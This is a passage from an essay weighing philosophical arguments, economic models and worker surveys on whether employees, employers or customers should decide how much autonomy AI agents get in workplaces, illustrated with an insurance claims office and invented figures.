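The better case for a stronger right is about incentives. A handler who explains exactly where the agent fails helps her employer fix it and then replace her. She might sensibly keep quiet unless she has some power over what happens next. González-Ricoy and Magaña list workers' greater willingness to share information with managers as one benefit of participation and ownership. But a guarantee against dismissal might also persuade her to share the same information, so even this argument doesn't show that workers should have a veto.

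Defenders of workplace democracy should probably not base workers' right to vote on their knowledge. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) answers the common complaint that employees lack the expertise to run a firm by comparing the firm to the state. Democratic states don't test voters' knowledge before letting them vote. If the right depended on knowledge, workers would lose it as soon as the vendor understood the task better than they did. Workers' knowledge also fades. Once the agent has run at L5 for a few years, with no handler reading files, there may be nobody left who knows details such as what the plumber does with his mop.

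### Meaningful work

1. Some tasks are worth doing oneself, apart from the pay.
2. An agent with high autonomy takes those tasks away or reduces them to clicking "approve".
3. Workers have a claim to keep tasks of this kind.
4. So they should have a say in which tasks the agent does alone.

González-Ricoy points out that work is where people find recognition, company, self-realisation and the sense of contributing something, and that these are often hard to find elsewhere. Work is therefore more than a way to pay for other things, though Sinnicks and Reeves (2023) observe in *Work* that it looks like one at first. Ruth Yeoman, in a passage reproduced in *Workplace Democracy*, aims to show that all work could be structured to make meaning possible.

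Even if a worker values a task, it is doubtful that her employer owes it to her. Insurance customers pay premiums to have their claims settled, and nobody promised the claims handler fulfilling work. Giving a task she enjoys to an AI agent may therefore harm her without wronging her.

Some of the satisfaction workers take in a task also depends on their work being needed. A claims handler who is proud of helping flood victims may feel less proud if she learns that the agent would have paid them the same sum a week earlier. She may still enjoy using her skill, but that is a poor reason to make the victims wait. The argument is stronger where having a worker do the task harms customers little, or where the task trains judgement that the office will need later.

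People also find different things meaningful. One claims handler enjoys talking to claimants and hates checking invoices, while another feels the opposite way. A vote on which tasks are worth keeping would impose the majority's taste on everybody.

### "They agreed to the job and can leave"

*Equality and Freedom in the Workplace* (Anderson 2022) sets out the reasoning behind this objection before criticising it. On the laissez-faire view, workers get some compensation for every unpleasant term in their contracts, so a state that reserves a right for them interferes with both sides' freedom to make a deal. On this view, the handler is in effect paid to put up with the agent. She might prefer the extra pay to a vote, and a law that gave her the vote could reduce her pay.

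Anderson's main reply is that most workers never negotiate the limits of their employer's authority. The law sets the standard terms, and people choose among employers who all offer them. She compares this with coverture, the old marriage law under which a wife lost control of her property. Even if every bride had consented and could divorce at will, women could still have objected to the terms. Likewise, if every insurer lets its AI agent refuse claims on its own, a claims handler can't avoid working with such an agent by moving to another insurer.

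This reply applies less strongly to a programmer with three job offers than to a clerk with none. Critics of workplace democracy can fairly say that a flexible labour market protects some people quite well. A right that workers could collectively and temporarily trade for higher pay would also answer much of the complaint about lost freedom.

### Owners bear the financial risk

It seems reasonable that the people who bear the cost of a decision should make it, and that owners should control what they own. Shareholders lose money if the agent pays fraudulent claims, and they may lose more if the staff hold it at L1 while competitors run theirs at L5.

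Ownership alone is weak support for the objection. In an example from Christopher McMahon, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lending friends your car doesn't give you authority over everything they do. Similarly, owning an agent gives the insurer rights over the software, but its authority over the handlers needs another basis. Risk is a better argument, but workers bear risk too and find it harder to spread, since an investor can hold shares in twenty insurers while the clerk has one job. Angell and Huseby add that a large sum of money doesn't always mean a strong interest, because a loss that a billionaire hardly notices may matter less than a poor person's loss of a way of life.

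Workers and owners both have a stake in how much autonomy AI agents have. Owners therefore shouldn't decide alone, but this doesn't show that workers should. Owners who bear the losses and have no control can also take their capital elsewhere, which wouldn't help anyone who works there.

### Customers and patients may lose

Worker control can harm people who have no vote in the decision. If a hospital's nurses insist on approving every message its AI agent sends, some patients will hear about openings from cancelled appointments too late to take them. The nurses might have good reasons for insisting, but they might also be protecting their jobs.

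*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that unions bargaining over AI act as representatives of the people, and that agencies shouldn't override the results with their own guidelines. This goes too far in a hospital, because a nurses' union answers to nurses, and patients who dislike what it negotiated can't vote it out.

Managers don't answer to patients or policyholders any more than workers do, and an insurer's managers may be happy with a high rate of refusals. Workers' interests sometimes coincide with customers', as when a call-centre worker and a policyholder with a ruined kitchen both want someone to check refusals before they go out. The sensible protection is minimum legal standards for accuracy, delay and appeals that bind whoever sets the AI's level of autonomy. Where no such standards exist, workers' lack of accountability to patients is a serious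 objection to a worker veto, which could leave patients stuck with a bad arrangement. At the least, a veto would need an exception for urgent safety fixes.

### Present workers may block gains for future ones

Current workers' decisions about an agent's autonomy can harm future workers, who have no vote. Staff near retirement could keep the agent at L1 for the rest of their careers and leave their successors a firm that can't compete. They could also let the agent take over all the junior tasks in return for a guarantee of their own jobs, leaving next year's school leavers with no entry-level work.

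Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out of a decision doesn't violate the principle of affected interests. This argument doesn't apply to the insurer's 2030 applicants, because most of them are already alive.

A time limit helps more, because if a cap on autonomy lapses after a year unless both sides renew it, current staff can delay a change but can't easily prevent it for a generation. It does less to stop them from trading away junior jobs, since people who were never hired can't ask for a review. Seats for trainees might help a little. Shareholders have some reason to care about the firm's future, but little reason to care who gets a first job there.

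### Workers disagree among themselves

Suppose an office has sixty handlers and eight payment clerks. The handlers vote to give an AI agent the payment tool because it saves them a step. The vote passes sixty to eight, and the clerks lose their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns about this kind of majority rule and notes that unions have often excluded workers by gender, race or migration status. Part-time staff are also easy to overlook because they are around less.

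Weighted votes could reverse the result. If each of the eight clerks' votes counted ten times, the clerks would win by eighty to sixty. At a weight of seven, they would lose by fifty-six to sixty, so whoever chose the weight would decide the outcome. It is probably better to give the minority protections that no vote can remove, such as retraining before the tool is introduced.

Disagreement among workers is a reason to have common rules only where the office needs them. It doesn't justify leaving everything to managers, who also disagree with one another and with their staff.

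### Workers under time pressure may choose too much autonomy

Workers who control an agent's autonomy can benefit from a choice that harms someone else. At half past four, with forty claims left, a claims handler can switch the agent to L5 and go home on time, even if she knows it's unwise, and a claimant may be wrongly refused as a result. Experiments can measure how well people check agents, but this objection to worker control applies even when the handler isn't careless.

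The pressure usually comes from targets that the employer sets, and an employer with a backlog faces the same temptation, so the objection doesn't favour managers. It does count against letting each handler decide on the spot. The staff could instead agree in advance on a cap that still applies when they are under pressure. But if the whole team's bonus depends on volume, they may vote for a high cap too. A say over the agent's level of autonomy then does little good without a say over the workload, and customers need a limit set from outside the organisation.

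### The form of influence each argument supports

If they succeed, the five arguments justify quite different rights:

- *Affected interests* supports a joint decision in which the groups with most at stake have the most weight. It is the only one of the five that clearly reaches the payment clerk, and it gives customers at least a hearing.
- *Workplace authority* supports a joint decision between the employer and elected representatives, above all where the agent directs people's work. The two sides may deadlock, a risk that *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* raises about firms with one chamber for shareholders and one for workers, so they need an arbitrator or some other way to break a tie.
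- *Responsibility* supports a personal veto over what goes out under one's own name, or release from the blame. The employer can choose which, unless the law fixes the responsibility on the worker.
- *Knowledge* supports consultation before the level changes, preferably with a duty to answer what the workers say and some protection for those who say it.
- *Meaningful work* supports individual choice below a cap, where the choice costs customers and colleagues little.

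None of these arguments for worker control supports letting workers alone decide how much autonomy AI agents have. Each rests on something that other people can also have, such as a stake in the decision, a share of the responsibility or some of the relevant knowledge.

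## What economic theory predicts when workers decide

Employers, workers and customers would each choose a different autonomy level for the same AI agent, because each group counts different gains and losses. Economists have modeled what happens when the right to decide passes from one group to another. Most of these models predate AI agents and concern larger matters, such as who runs or owns a firm, but they apply quite easily to a single decision, such as how much autonomy an AI agent has.

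### Why employers offer too little power and workers want too much

Most Western European countries require firms above a certain size to have a works council. In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) argue that firms may not set up councils voluntarily, even if councils make them more productive, because workers' power affects both how much a firm and its workers gain in total and how they divide that gain.

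Let *x* be the workers' power, and *R*(*x*) the total gain that the firm and its workers divide. *R* rises with *x* at first because decisions improve, but falls beyond some point because managers no longer have enough control. The workers' share of the gain, *T*(*x*), always rises with *x*, because more power always helps them bargain.

The employer keeps (1 − *T*) × *R*. That amount is largest where

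*R*′ = *T*′*R* / (1 − *T*)

*R*′ and *T*′ are the rates at which the total and the workers' share change as the workers' power grows. Every term on the right is positive, so the total is still rising at the point where the employer stops giving workers more power. Beyond that point, the employer would lose more from its smaller share than it would gain from the larger total. The workers receive *T* × *R*, and the same calculation for them gives *R*′ = −*T*′*R* / *T*, which is negative, so they would keep increasing their power after the total had begun to fall.

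With invented figures for the different rights that workers might have over an agent's autonomy level, the model looks like this:

| Workers' right | Total gain | Workers' share | Employer gets | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Information | 120 | 10% | 108 | 12 |
| Consultation | 130 | 20% | 104 | 26 |
| Joint decision | 140 | 30% | 98 | 42 |
| Veto | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
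| Sole decision | 90 | 60% | 36 | 54 |

The employer would offer information, the workers would ask for a veto, and a joint decision would give the two sides the highest combined total. Suppose that elections and meetings cost 10 whichever right the workers have. The most the employer can get with any of these rights then falls to 99, so it prefers to offer none, although a joint decision would still leave 130 to share.

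The model assumes, without proof, that some worker power improves decisions. If it didn't, the total would fall as soon as workers had any power, and the employer would be right to refuse. Nobody knows how much worker power would maximize the total in a real office. Freeman and Lazear suggest only that some average of what the two sides want should come closer to that amount than either side's own choice. Later studies measure what councils do in practice.

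If someone outside the firm fixed the workers' share, that would in principle solve the problem, because both sides would then want whatever made the total largest. Freeman and Lazear doubt that anyone can fully separate the workers' share from their authority, because workers can bargain with that authority. Managers in Germany described works councils that traded their rights over holiday dates for pay or benefits above the industry agreement. Still, an insurer has less to fear from a council with rights over its AI agent if a national agreement sets most of its workers' pay.

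### How a say can raise the total

Part of the gain from letting workers decide comes from what they know. In one of Freeman and Lazear's examples, a firm asks its staff how much pay they would give up for a benefit. Those who love the benefit pretend only to like it so that the firm will charge them less, and the firm learns nothing from the answers. Freeman and Lazear conclude that workers need some control over how the firm uses their information before they will give it truthfully. By the same reasoning, a claims handler who knows where an AI agent fails needs some control over how the firm uses that knowledge before sharing it truthfully.

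Workers also need information from managers. Suppose the insurer announces that it will have to close the office unless the agent moves from L3 to L4. The handlers can't check the claim, and managers would have a reason to make it even if it were false. Say the handlers value working at L3 at 10, working at L4 at 8, and losing their jobs at 2. If *p* is the probability that the firm is doing fine, refusing is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average and agreeing is worth 8, so they should refuse whenever *p* is above 0.75. Staff at a firm that usually does well will therefore refuse, and in a bad year the office will close. Representatives with a right to see the accounts could confirm that the firm was in trouble. The original model is about a dispute over the pace of work, but the same reasoning applies here.

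But consultation takes time, and nearly every manager in the interviews that Freeman and Lazear used complained of the delay. Freeman and Lazear compare it to a huddle in American football, which uses up time for one of a team's remaining plays but may produce a better one. Suppose a team has time for either two plays without a huddle or one with it. If each play without a huddle has a 29% chance of scoring, the team has just under a 50% chance of scoring at least once, so the huddle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of scoring on a play to 50%. Delay probably matters more for AI agents than it did for presses and looms, because vendors update software often. An office that consulted workers on every update would spend much of its time doing so. A standing rule about which changes need discussion would take less time.

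### Holding the right without having control

A legal right to decide may give workers little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. Economists call the two parties in such models the "principal" and the "agent", but this section uses "superior" and "subordinate" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

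In the model, the superior and the subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. With probability *E* the superior finds out what each project is worth, and then she picks the one she likes best, worth *B* to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who finds out with probability *e* and recommends his own favourite. That is worth only a fraction *α* of *B* to her on average. Her expected result, before the cost of her own effort, is

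*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

A superior who hasn't investigated the options approves whatever her subordinate proposes, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both make a superior more likely to rubber-stamp proposals.

The handler who approves 200 refusals a day is a superior in this sense, and the AI agent supplies the recommendations. If she has time to read only 20 of the files, she has real authority over only those 20 refusals. Similarly, a works council with the right to set the agent's autonomy level will tend to approve what managers propose if everything it knows about the agent comes from the vendor's slides. Access to the agent's error records, and time to study them, may help the council more than a stronger vote would.

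Formal authority does affect real authority in one important way. People who can't be overruled have more reason to investigate, because they can act on what they find. Handlers who set the agent's level of autonomy themselves would have a motive to study its mistakes, but the insurer would lose control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate, as well as decisions she can trust him with, and keep those she already knows a lot about. On this view, the insurer might let handlers decide how the agent presents a file but set the ceiling on automatic payments itself.

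A superior can also partly delegate a decision by keeping a way to reverse it that takes so much effort that she will use it only when the stakes are high. For example, an insurer could let its staff set the AI agents' level of autonomy but keep an emergency override that requires a written justification and a review within a month.

### One office, five levels

Suppose the insurance office has worked out the gains and losses from each autonomy level, compared with L1. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of pounds a year. A negative loss is a gain. The workers gain at L2 because the agent takes over dull look-ups, and they lose heavily at L5 because some of them lose their jobs. The customers' losses come from the agent's errors.

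| Level | Employer's saving | Workers' loss | Customers' loss | Net gain, employer and workers | Net gain, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 60 | −20 | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| L3 | 110 | 0 | 15 | 110 | **95** |
| L4 | 140 | 25 | 40 | **115** | 75 |
| L5 | 160 | 110 | 90 | 50 | −40 |

An employer who decides alone picks L5, which saves it the most, while workers who decide alone pick L2, the only level that makes them better off. Neither choice is best for the office as a whole, and the employer's does more harm than good overall.

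If the two sides can bargain and pay each other, they settle on L4 whoever holds the right to decide. If the insurer holds it, bargaining starts from L5. Moving down to L4 costs the insurer 20 and saves the workers 85, so both are better off if the workers pay the insurer anything between 20 and 85, perhaps by accepting a smaller pay rise. If the workers hold the right, bargaining starts from L2. Moving up to L4 earns the insurer another 80 and costs the workers 45, so the insurer can pay them anything between 45 and 80. Both bargains stop at L4 because any further move would cost one side more than the other gains.

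This is an instance of the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. If people can bargain freely and at no cost, they reach the arrangement with the largest joint gain, whoever held the right at the start. The right still decides who pays. Suppose the two sides always split the gain from bargaining equally:

| Who holds the right | Payment | Employer ends with | Workers end with |
|---|---|---|---|
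| Employer | Workers pay 52.5 | 192.5 | −77.5 |
| Workers | Employer pays 62.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 |

The right to set the agent's level is worth £115,000 a year to the workers, even though the agent runs at L4 whoever holds that right. A dispute over who sets the level can therefore be mostly about money.

The bargain goes past L3 because customers take no part in it. Moving from L3 to L4 gains the insurer 30 and costs the workers 25, which leaves them 5 better off together, but customers lose another 25. Thousands of policyholders can't easily organize to pay the office to be more careful. The insurer could have a financial reason to consider them if it had to compensate them in full for the agent's errors. Its net saving would then be 0, 55, 95, 100 and 70 at the five levels, so it would choose L4 on its own and L3 after bargaining with the workers. The office needs both worker control and liability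 to customers to reach the best level, because the first makes the insurer take account of the workers' losses and the second makes it take account of the customers' losses.

### What stops the bargain

Freeman and Lazear get a more pessimistic result than Coase because in their model the amount of worker power determines both the size of the gain and how the two sides divide it. The two sides can't choose the level of power that produces the largest gain and then divide that gain with cash payments. Real offices are somewhere between the two models, and three things tend to get in the way of a bargain.

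**Bargaining costs.** The bargain is worth 65 to the two sides together if they start from L5, and 35 if they start from L2. If meetings, lawyers and delay cost 50, only the first bargain goes ahead, so the agent runs at L4 when the employer holds the right and at L2 when the workers do. If talks cost more than 65, neither bargain goes ahead and whoever holds the right gets their way. The joint gain is then 80 if the workers decide and 50 if the employer does, because the workers lose 130 if the agent runs at L5 rather than L2, while the employer loses only 100 if it runs at L2 rather than L5. When bargaining fails, the joint gain is higher if the right belongs to the side whose choice harms the other less, and with other figures that could easily be the employer.

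**Workers may be unable to pay.** In the countries that Freeman and Lazear describe, works councils generally can't negotiate wages, so a council may have nothing to pay the employer with. Even where workers can pay, each would rather let the others do it, and the payment clerk who is about to lose her job is the least able to contribute. An employer can pay more easily because it has the money and doesn't need to get many people to contribute. If the aim is a deal, this favours giving workers the right to decide. The two sides can also trade without money, for example by exchanging a higher level of AI autonomy for retraining or a job guarantee.

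Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. The workers know better than the insurer how much L4 would bother them, and they have an incentive to exaggerate. If they demand 85 to move from L2 to L4, the insurer will refuse because it gains only 80, even though 45 would be enough to compensate them. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem*, McKelvey and Page (2000) had pairs of people bargain in a laboratory. Pairs with private information reached significantly less efficient outcomes than pairs with complete information, and talks often broke down, which the Coase theorem doesn't predict. Shared records of the agent's savings and errors would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't show how much a handler minds losing the interesting files.

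### Automation that pays the firm but not the economy

An employer's choice of L5 can be wasteful even when the agent makes no mistakes. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs that pay more than the worker could get elsewhere, for reasons such as union contracts, licensing rules or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Economists call the difference a *rent*, which doesn't include extra pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions.

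Say a payment clerk at an insurer earns £30,000, her work would be worth £24,000 in another job, and software that does the same work costs £27,000. The insurer saves £3,000 by replacing her, but she loses £6,000. Together they lose £3,000, because the software costs £3,000 more than the work it frees up is worth elsewhere. Firms have a reason to make this kind of wasteful replacement most often in the jobs with the largest rents, meaning the largest gaps between pay and what the work would be worth elsewhere, because those jobs look the most expensive.

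Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016 displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. The cost savings raised productivity by 3%, but the loss of these better-paid jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain. The estimates cover earlier technology, such as industrial robots and office software, and don't directly measure the effects of AI agents.

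The model's conclusion does not apply when workers and firms bargain efficiently over both pay and jobs. The clerk could accept a pay cut of between £3,000 and £6,000, which would leave both her and the insurer better off than if it replaced her. A union that can raise wages but has no say over technology may lead to more automation, because each pay rise gives the employer another reason to replace workers. A veto over technology can also be wasteful. If the software cost only £20,000, replacing the clerk would be efficient, and a veto that prevented it would waste £4,000 a year.

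Firms may also automate too fast. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) considers workers who need time to find new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on while they look. Much of the gain from automation arrives later, as displaced workers settle into other work. Firms automate too fast because they act for shareholders, who can wait for that gain, while displaced workers need money sooner. In the model, a government that cares only about efficiency should slow automation while workers move, then stop intervening. This raises welfare by about 4%, measured in consumption, which is more than a one-off payment of $10,000 to each displaced worker achieves.

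Applied to a workplace, Beraja and Zorzi's model would mean moving AI agents slowly from L3 to L5, with notice at each step. It gives little support to a permanent cap on autonomy. The model also assumes that a government chooses the speed for the whole economy, whereas staff in one office would have no reason to limit the delay to what suits everybody else.

### When workers want different levels

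This section has so far treated workers as if they all had the same preference. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, argues that disagreement is one of the main costs of letting a group control a firm. Members spend time informing themselves, arguing and forming coalitions, and they may still choose badly, because a vote can favour whoever is better informed or controls the agenda. His evidence is that when firms have many owners, those owners almost always have very similar interests. Employee-owned firms tend to belong to one kind of worker, such as a bus company's drivers or a law firm's senior lawyers. Some leading law firms used to divide their profits strictly by age, apparently to avoid arguments about who deserved more. Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, found that employee ownership is relatively efficient in many circumstances, as long as those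 in control have very similar interests.

Skillman and Dow (2005), in *Collective Choice and Control Rights in Firms*, accept that workers disagree more than investors but give a different reason. Investors who dislike a firm's policy can easily move their money, so competition between firms leads them to share the same goal. Workers can't change jobs as easily when they dislike how much autonomy an agent has. If Skillman and Dow are right, workers will disagree most where they have few other employers to choose from, which is also where they most need a say.

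Both papers are about control of a whole firm. A vote on one setting gives people much less to argue about, and economists have a standard result for it. Suppose the office's nine handlers want these levels:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5

The middle value, or *median*, is 3. L3 beats L4 with the votes of the five handlers who want 3 or less, and it beats L2 with the votes of the six who want 3 or more. Any other level would lose to L3 in the same way. This is the median voter theorem, which holds whenever the options form a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite.

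Now let the four payment clerks vote as well. They want 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the thirteen preferences in order are

1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5

When clerks can vote, the median preference falls to L2, which beats L3 by seven votes to six, even though nobody has changed their mind. So whoever decides whether clerks can vote in effect decides the level of autonomy.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, which is true of any vote with equal weights. Hansmann makes the related point that a majority vote may produce the median owner's choice when the average preference would be a better guide. Discussion can help a little. Freeman and Lazear think a council can convey strength of feeling better than a ballot, though a small council may misjudge how many workers prefer each option. If 60% of a workforce prefers one option, a majority of five randomly chosen representatives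 will prefer the other 32% of the time. If 70% prefer the first option, the figure is 16%.

The theorem fails if some people rank the middle level last. A handler might most like an agent that works alone (L5), next best one that does nothing without her (L1), and least of all one that keeps interrupting her for advice (L3). Suppose a third of the staff share this ranking, another third rank the levels L1, L3, L5, and the rest rank them L3, L5, L1. Then L1 beats L3, L3 beats L5, and L5 beats L1, each by two to one. The winner depends on the order of the votes, so the manager who sets the agenda can choose the winner.

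### A vote, a cap or a veto

A vote for one level leaves most people with a level they didn't want. A cap lets each handler choose anything up to a maximum. To compare them, suppose that each of the nine handlers' desks contributes a ninth of the office totals given earlier, for whatever level she runs:

| Rule | Handlers who get their preferred level | Net gain, everyone (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
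| One level for all, handlers vote (L3) | 2 of 9 | 95 |
| One level for all, handlers and clerks vote (L2) | 2 of 9 | 75 |
| Cap at L3 | 5 of 9 | 80 |
| Cap at L2 | 3 of 9 | 67 |
| No cap | 9 of 9 | 46 |

Free choice suits every handler but is the worst rule for everyone combined, mainly because the two who choose L5 do so much damage. A cap at L3 prevents that damage but still does worse than a uniform L3, because three handlers stay at L1 or L2 and the insurer loses some of its saving. However, the calculation treats every desk as average, so it leaves out what a handler gains from working the way she likes. If that is worth more than about £1,700 a year to each of them on average, the cap is better than a uniform L3. Adding a minimum of L2 would raise the total under the cap to 88 and force only one more handler off her preferred level.

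People may also vote differently on a cap than on a uniform level. A handler who likes L2 has to oppose a uniform L4, but she can accept a cap at L4 and keep working at L2. This should make agreement easier, unless she expects managers to compare her output with that of colleagues at L4. Then she has a reason to vote for a low cap, even though it wouldn't bind her directly. The clerks have a reason to vote for a low cap in any case, because they care only about what the handlers' agents do.

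A veto over increases in autonomy helps the workers only if the agent starts at a low level. If it starts at L1, they will accept L2 but will want something in return for L4.

Codetermination with arbitration, which Freeman and Lazear describe in Germany, removes this dependence on the starting level. If both sides expect an arbitrator to impose L3, the agent will end up at L3 if talks fail, whatever level it started at. The insurer and the workers could still gain 5 between them by agreeing on L4, but a few meetings would cost more than that. They would probably stay at L3, which is also the best level for everyone taken together, including customers.

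This depends on what the arbitrator considers. One who looks only at the employer and the workers would impose L4. One who picks the midpoint between the two demands encourages both sides to exaggerate. If the insurer asks for L5 and the workers for L2, the midpoint is 3.5, so the workers would do better to ask for L1. Some arbitration systems avoid this by making the arbitrator choose one side's final offer unchanged. An extreme demand is then risky, because the arbitrator may well pick the other side's offer.

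## What workers say they want from agents

The votes and caps in the insurance office used made-up preferences. Researchers have asked similar questions of real workers, most of them in the United States. In the largest of these surveys, Shao and colleagues introduced the Human Agency Scale. They published the answers as a database called WORKBank, which other researchers now use to design and weight tests of AI models. Much of that work therefore depends on how Shao and colleagues worded two questions.

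### How Shao and colleagues asked

Between January and May 2025, researchers recruited 1,678 people through LinkedIn, flyers, and two sites for paid online work, Prolific and Upwork. They kept only occupations with at least ten respondents, which left 1,500 workers in 104 occupations. These workers rated 844 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. All 844 were regular tasks that a person can do on a computer.

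Each session started with a short spoken interview. Respondents described their job and software, the three tasks that took most of their time, and how they imagined using AI. Describing their normal working day was meant to help them rate tasks more carefully. They then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done.

Workers gave each task two main ratings from 1 to 5: how much they would want a fully capable AI system to do it (automation desire) and how much human involvement it would need (the Human Agency Scale).

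Separately, 52 AI experts rated how far current agents could automate each task and how much human involvement it would still need. Twenty-five of them were PhD students, 15 worked in industry, and the rest were postdocs and professors. At least two experts rated each task.

### Which tasks workers would hand over

Workers' average desire for automation was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. When workers rated a task at least 3, their most common reason was that automating it would free their time for higher-value work (69.4%).

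Tax preparers would hand over scheduling client appointments (5.0), and payroll clerks correcting past pay errors (4.6). But travel clerks wanted to keep tracing lost baggage (1.5), and editors wanted to keep writing (1.6). In the arts and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

Workers tend to want to hand over dull tasks and keep interesting ones, but not very reliably. Librarians wanted to keep cataloguing (1.7), while statisticians were happy to hand over reporting their results (4.5). Across all tasks, workers tended to want less automation when they enjoyed the task or feared losing their job, but the correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22).

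The rankings of individual tasks are shaky because tasks averaged at most about eight raters each. Every score among the twenty most wanted automations could have come from six people or fewer. A couple of tax preparers with unusually disorganized calendars could have put scheduling appointments at the top.

The more important problem with turning these averages into a rule is that people in the same job disagree. Shao and colleagues estimated that the task explains only about 5% of the variation in workers' desire for automation, after allowing for respondents' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. The rest was noise or disagreement between people rating the same task. The figure rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had chosen those tasks partly because raters agreed about them, which almost guarantees a higher figure.

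Some of the disagreement is related to experience. People with more than ten years in their occupation wanted slightly more automation (0.23 points) than those with one or two years, so an insurer can't assume that its veteran handlers are the ones resisting the agent. An autonomy level that matches the average preference for a task will still displease many of the people who do it, however the office combines their votes.

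### The four zones

Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones by comparing what workers wanted with what the experts thought agents could do:

| | Experts: agents can do it | Experts: agents can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green Light", 43.1% of tasks | "R&D Opportunity", 12.7% |
| Workers don't want it automated | "Red Light", 31.6% | "Low Priority", 12.6% |

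The top row adds up to 55.8% of tasks, but only 46.1% have a desire score above 3, so the cut-off for the zones is apparently lower than 3. Most tasks score near the middle of the scale, so a small change in the cut-off moves many of them from one row to the other.

The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.17). Agents were about as likely to be good at tasks workers wanted to keep as at tasks they wanted to lose. Start-ups don't seem to pay much attention to which tasks workers want automated. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products served, and 41.0% of the matches fell in the bottom row, which holds the tasks workers didn't want automated. They call this a mismatch, but that row holds 44.2% of all tasks, so the matches fell there about as often as they would have by chance.

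The experts' ratings are also out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and the best rate is now 15.8%. As agents improve, tasks move from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Workers should welcome this for the "R&D Opportunity" tasks. But the "Low Priority" tasks become "Red Light" ones, which agents can do and workers would rather they didn't. If all the "Low Priority" tasks moved, the "Red Light" zone would grow from 31.6% to 44.2% of tasks. Despite their name, workplaces may soon need a rule for these "Low Priority" tasks.

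### Involvement needed and involvement wanted

In the survey's best-known result, for 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement on the Human Agency Scale than experts did. The two groups chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, and workers chose a lower level for the remaining tasks, about a quarter of the total.

Workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership, in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). That percentage is a share of occupations, not of workers. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The experts mostly chose H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents.

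These are some of the occupations where the two groups differed most:

| Occupation | Commonest level, workers | Commonest level, AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Medical transcriptionists | H2 | H1 |
| Travel agents | H2 | H1 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |

Transcriptionists and travel agents disagreed with AI experts over whether an AI agent needs a little human help or none. Aerospace engineers thought they could give an agent considerably more autonomy than the experts would.

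Shao and colleagues call the workers' ratings "desired" levels, but they asked what each task would *need*, and their follow-up question shows how much the two can differ. Workers who answered H3 or above had to say why, and nearly all of the seven options described the task, such as that it takes physical action, requires specialist knowledge or needs a quality check. Only one option expressed a wish, and it covered high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control".

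Other researchers have interpreted the same question differently from one another. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which uses WORKBank to weight AI benchmarks by their value to workers, describes the answers as the involvement that workers "would like to retain". In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked another group of workers the question and interpreted the answers as how feasible those workers thought automation was.

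Some evidence supports the second reading. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they wanted an AI system to do and, separately, how much collaboration the task would need. After allowing for trust and other factors, they found that the two answers were unrelated. If "needed" meant "wanted", people who said a task needed a lot of collaboration should have wanted less of it automated.

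So the 47.5% probably reflects both a preference and a disagreement about what agents can do. The workers may have thought agents would fail without them, and the experts may have thought agents would manage. Either group could be right, since the workers knew the job and the experts knew the software. The experts also agreed only moderately with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.539 for capability and 0.511 for human involvement. Some of the gap between workers and experts could therefore come from which experts rated a task.

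Before an insurer or a union cites the survey, it should ask the claims handlers whether they doubt the agent or want to make the decision themselves.

### Tasks that give joy and tasks that seem pointless

Two 2026 studies looked at what makes people want to keep a task. They share two researchers and apparently the same 202 US workers, who rated 171 familiar tasks, so they don't count as independent evidence.

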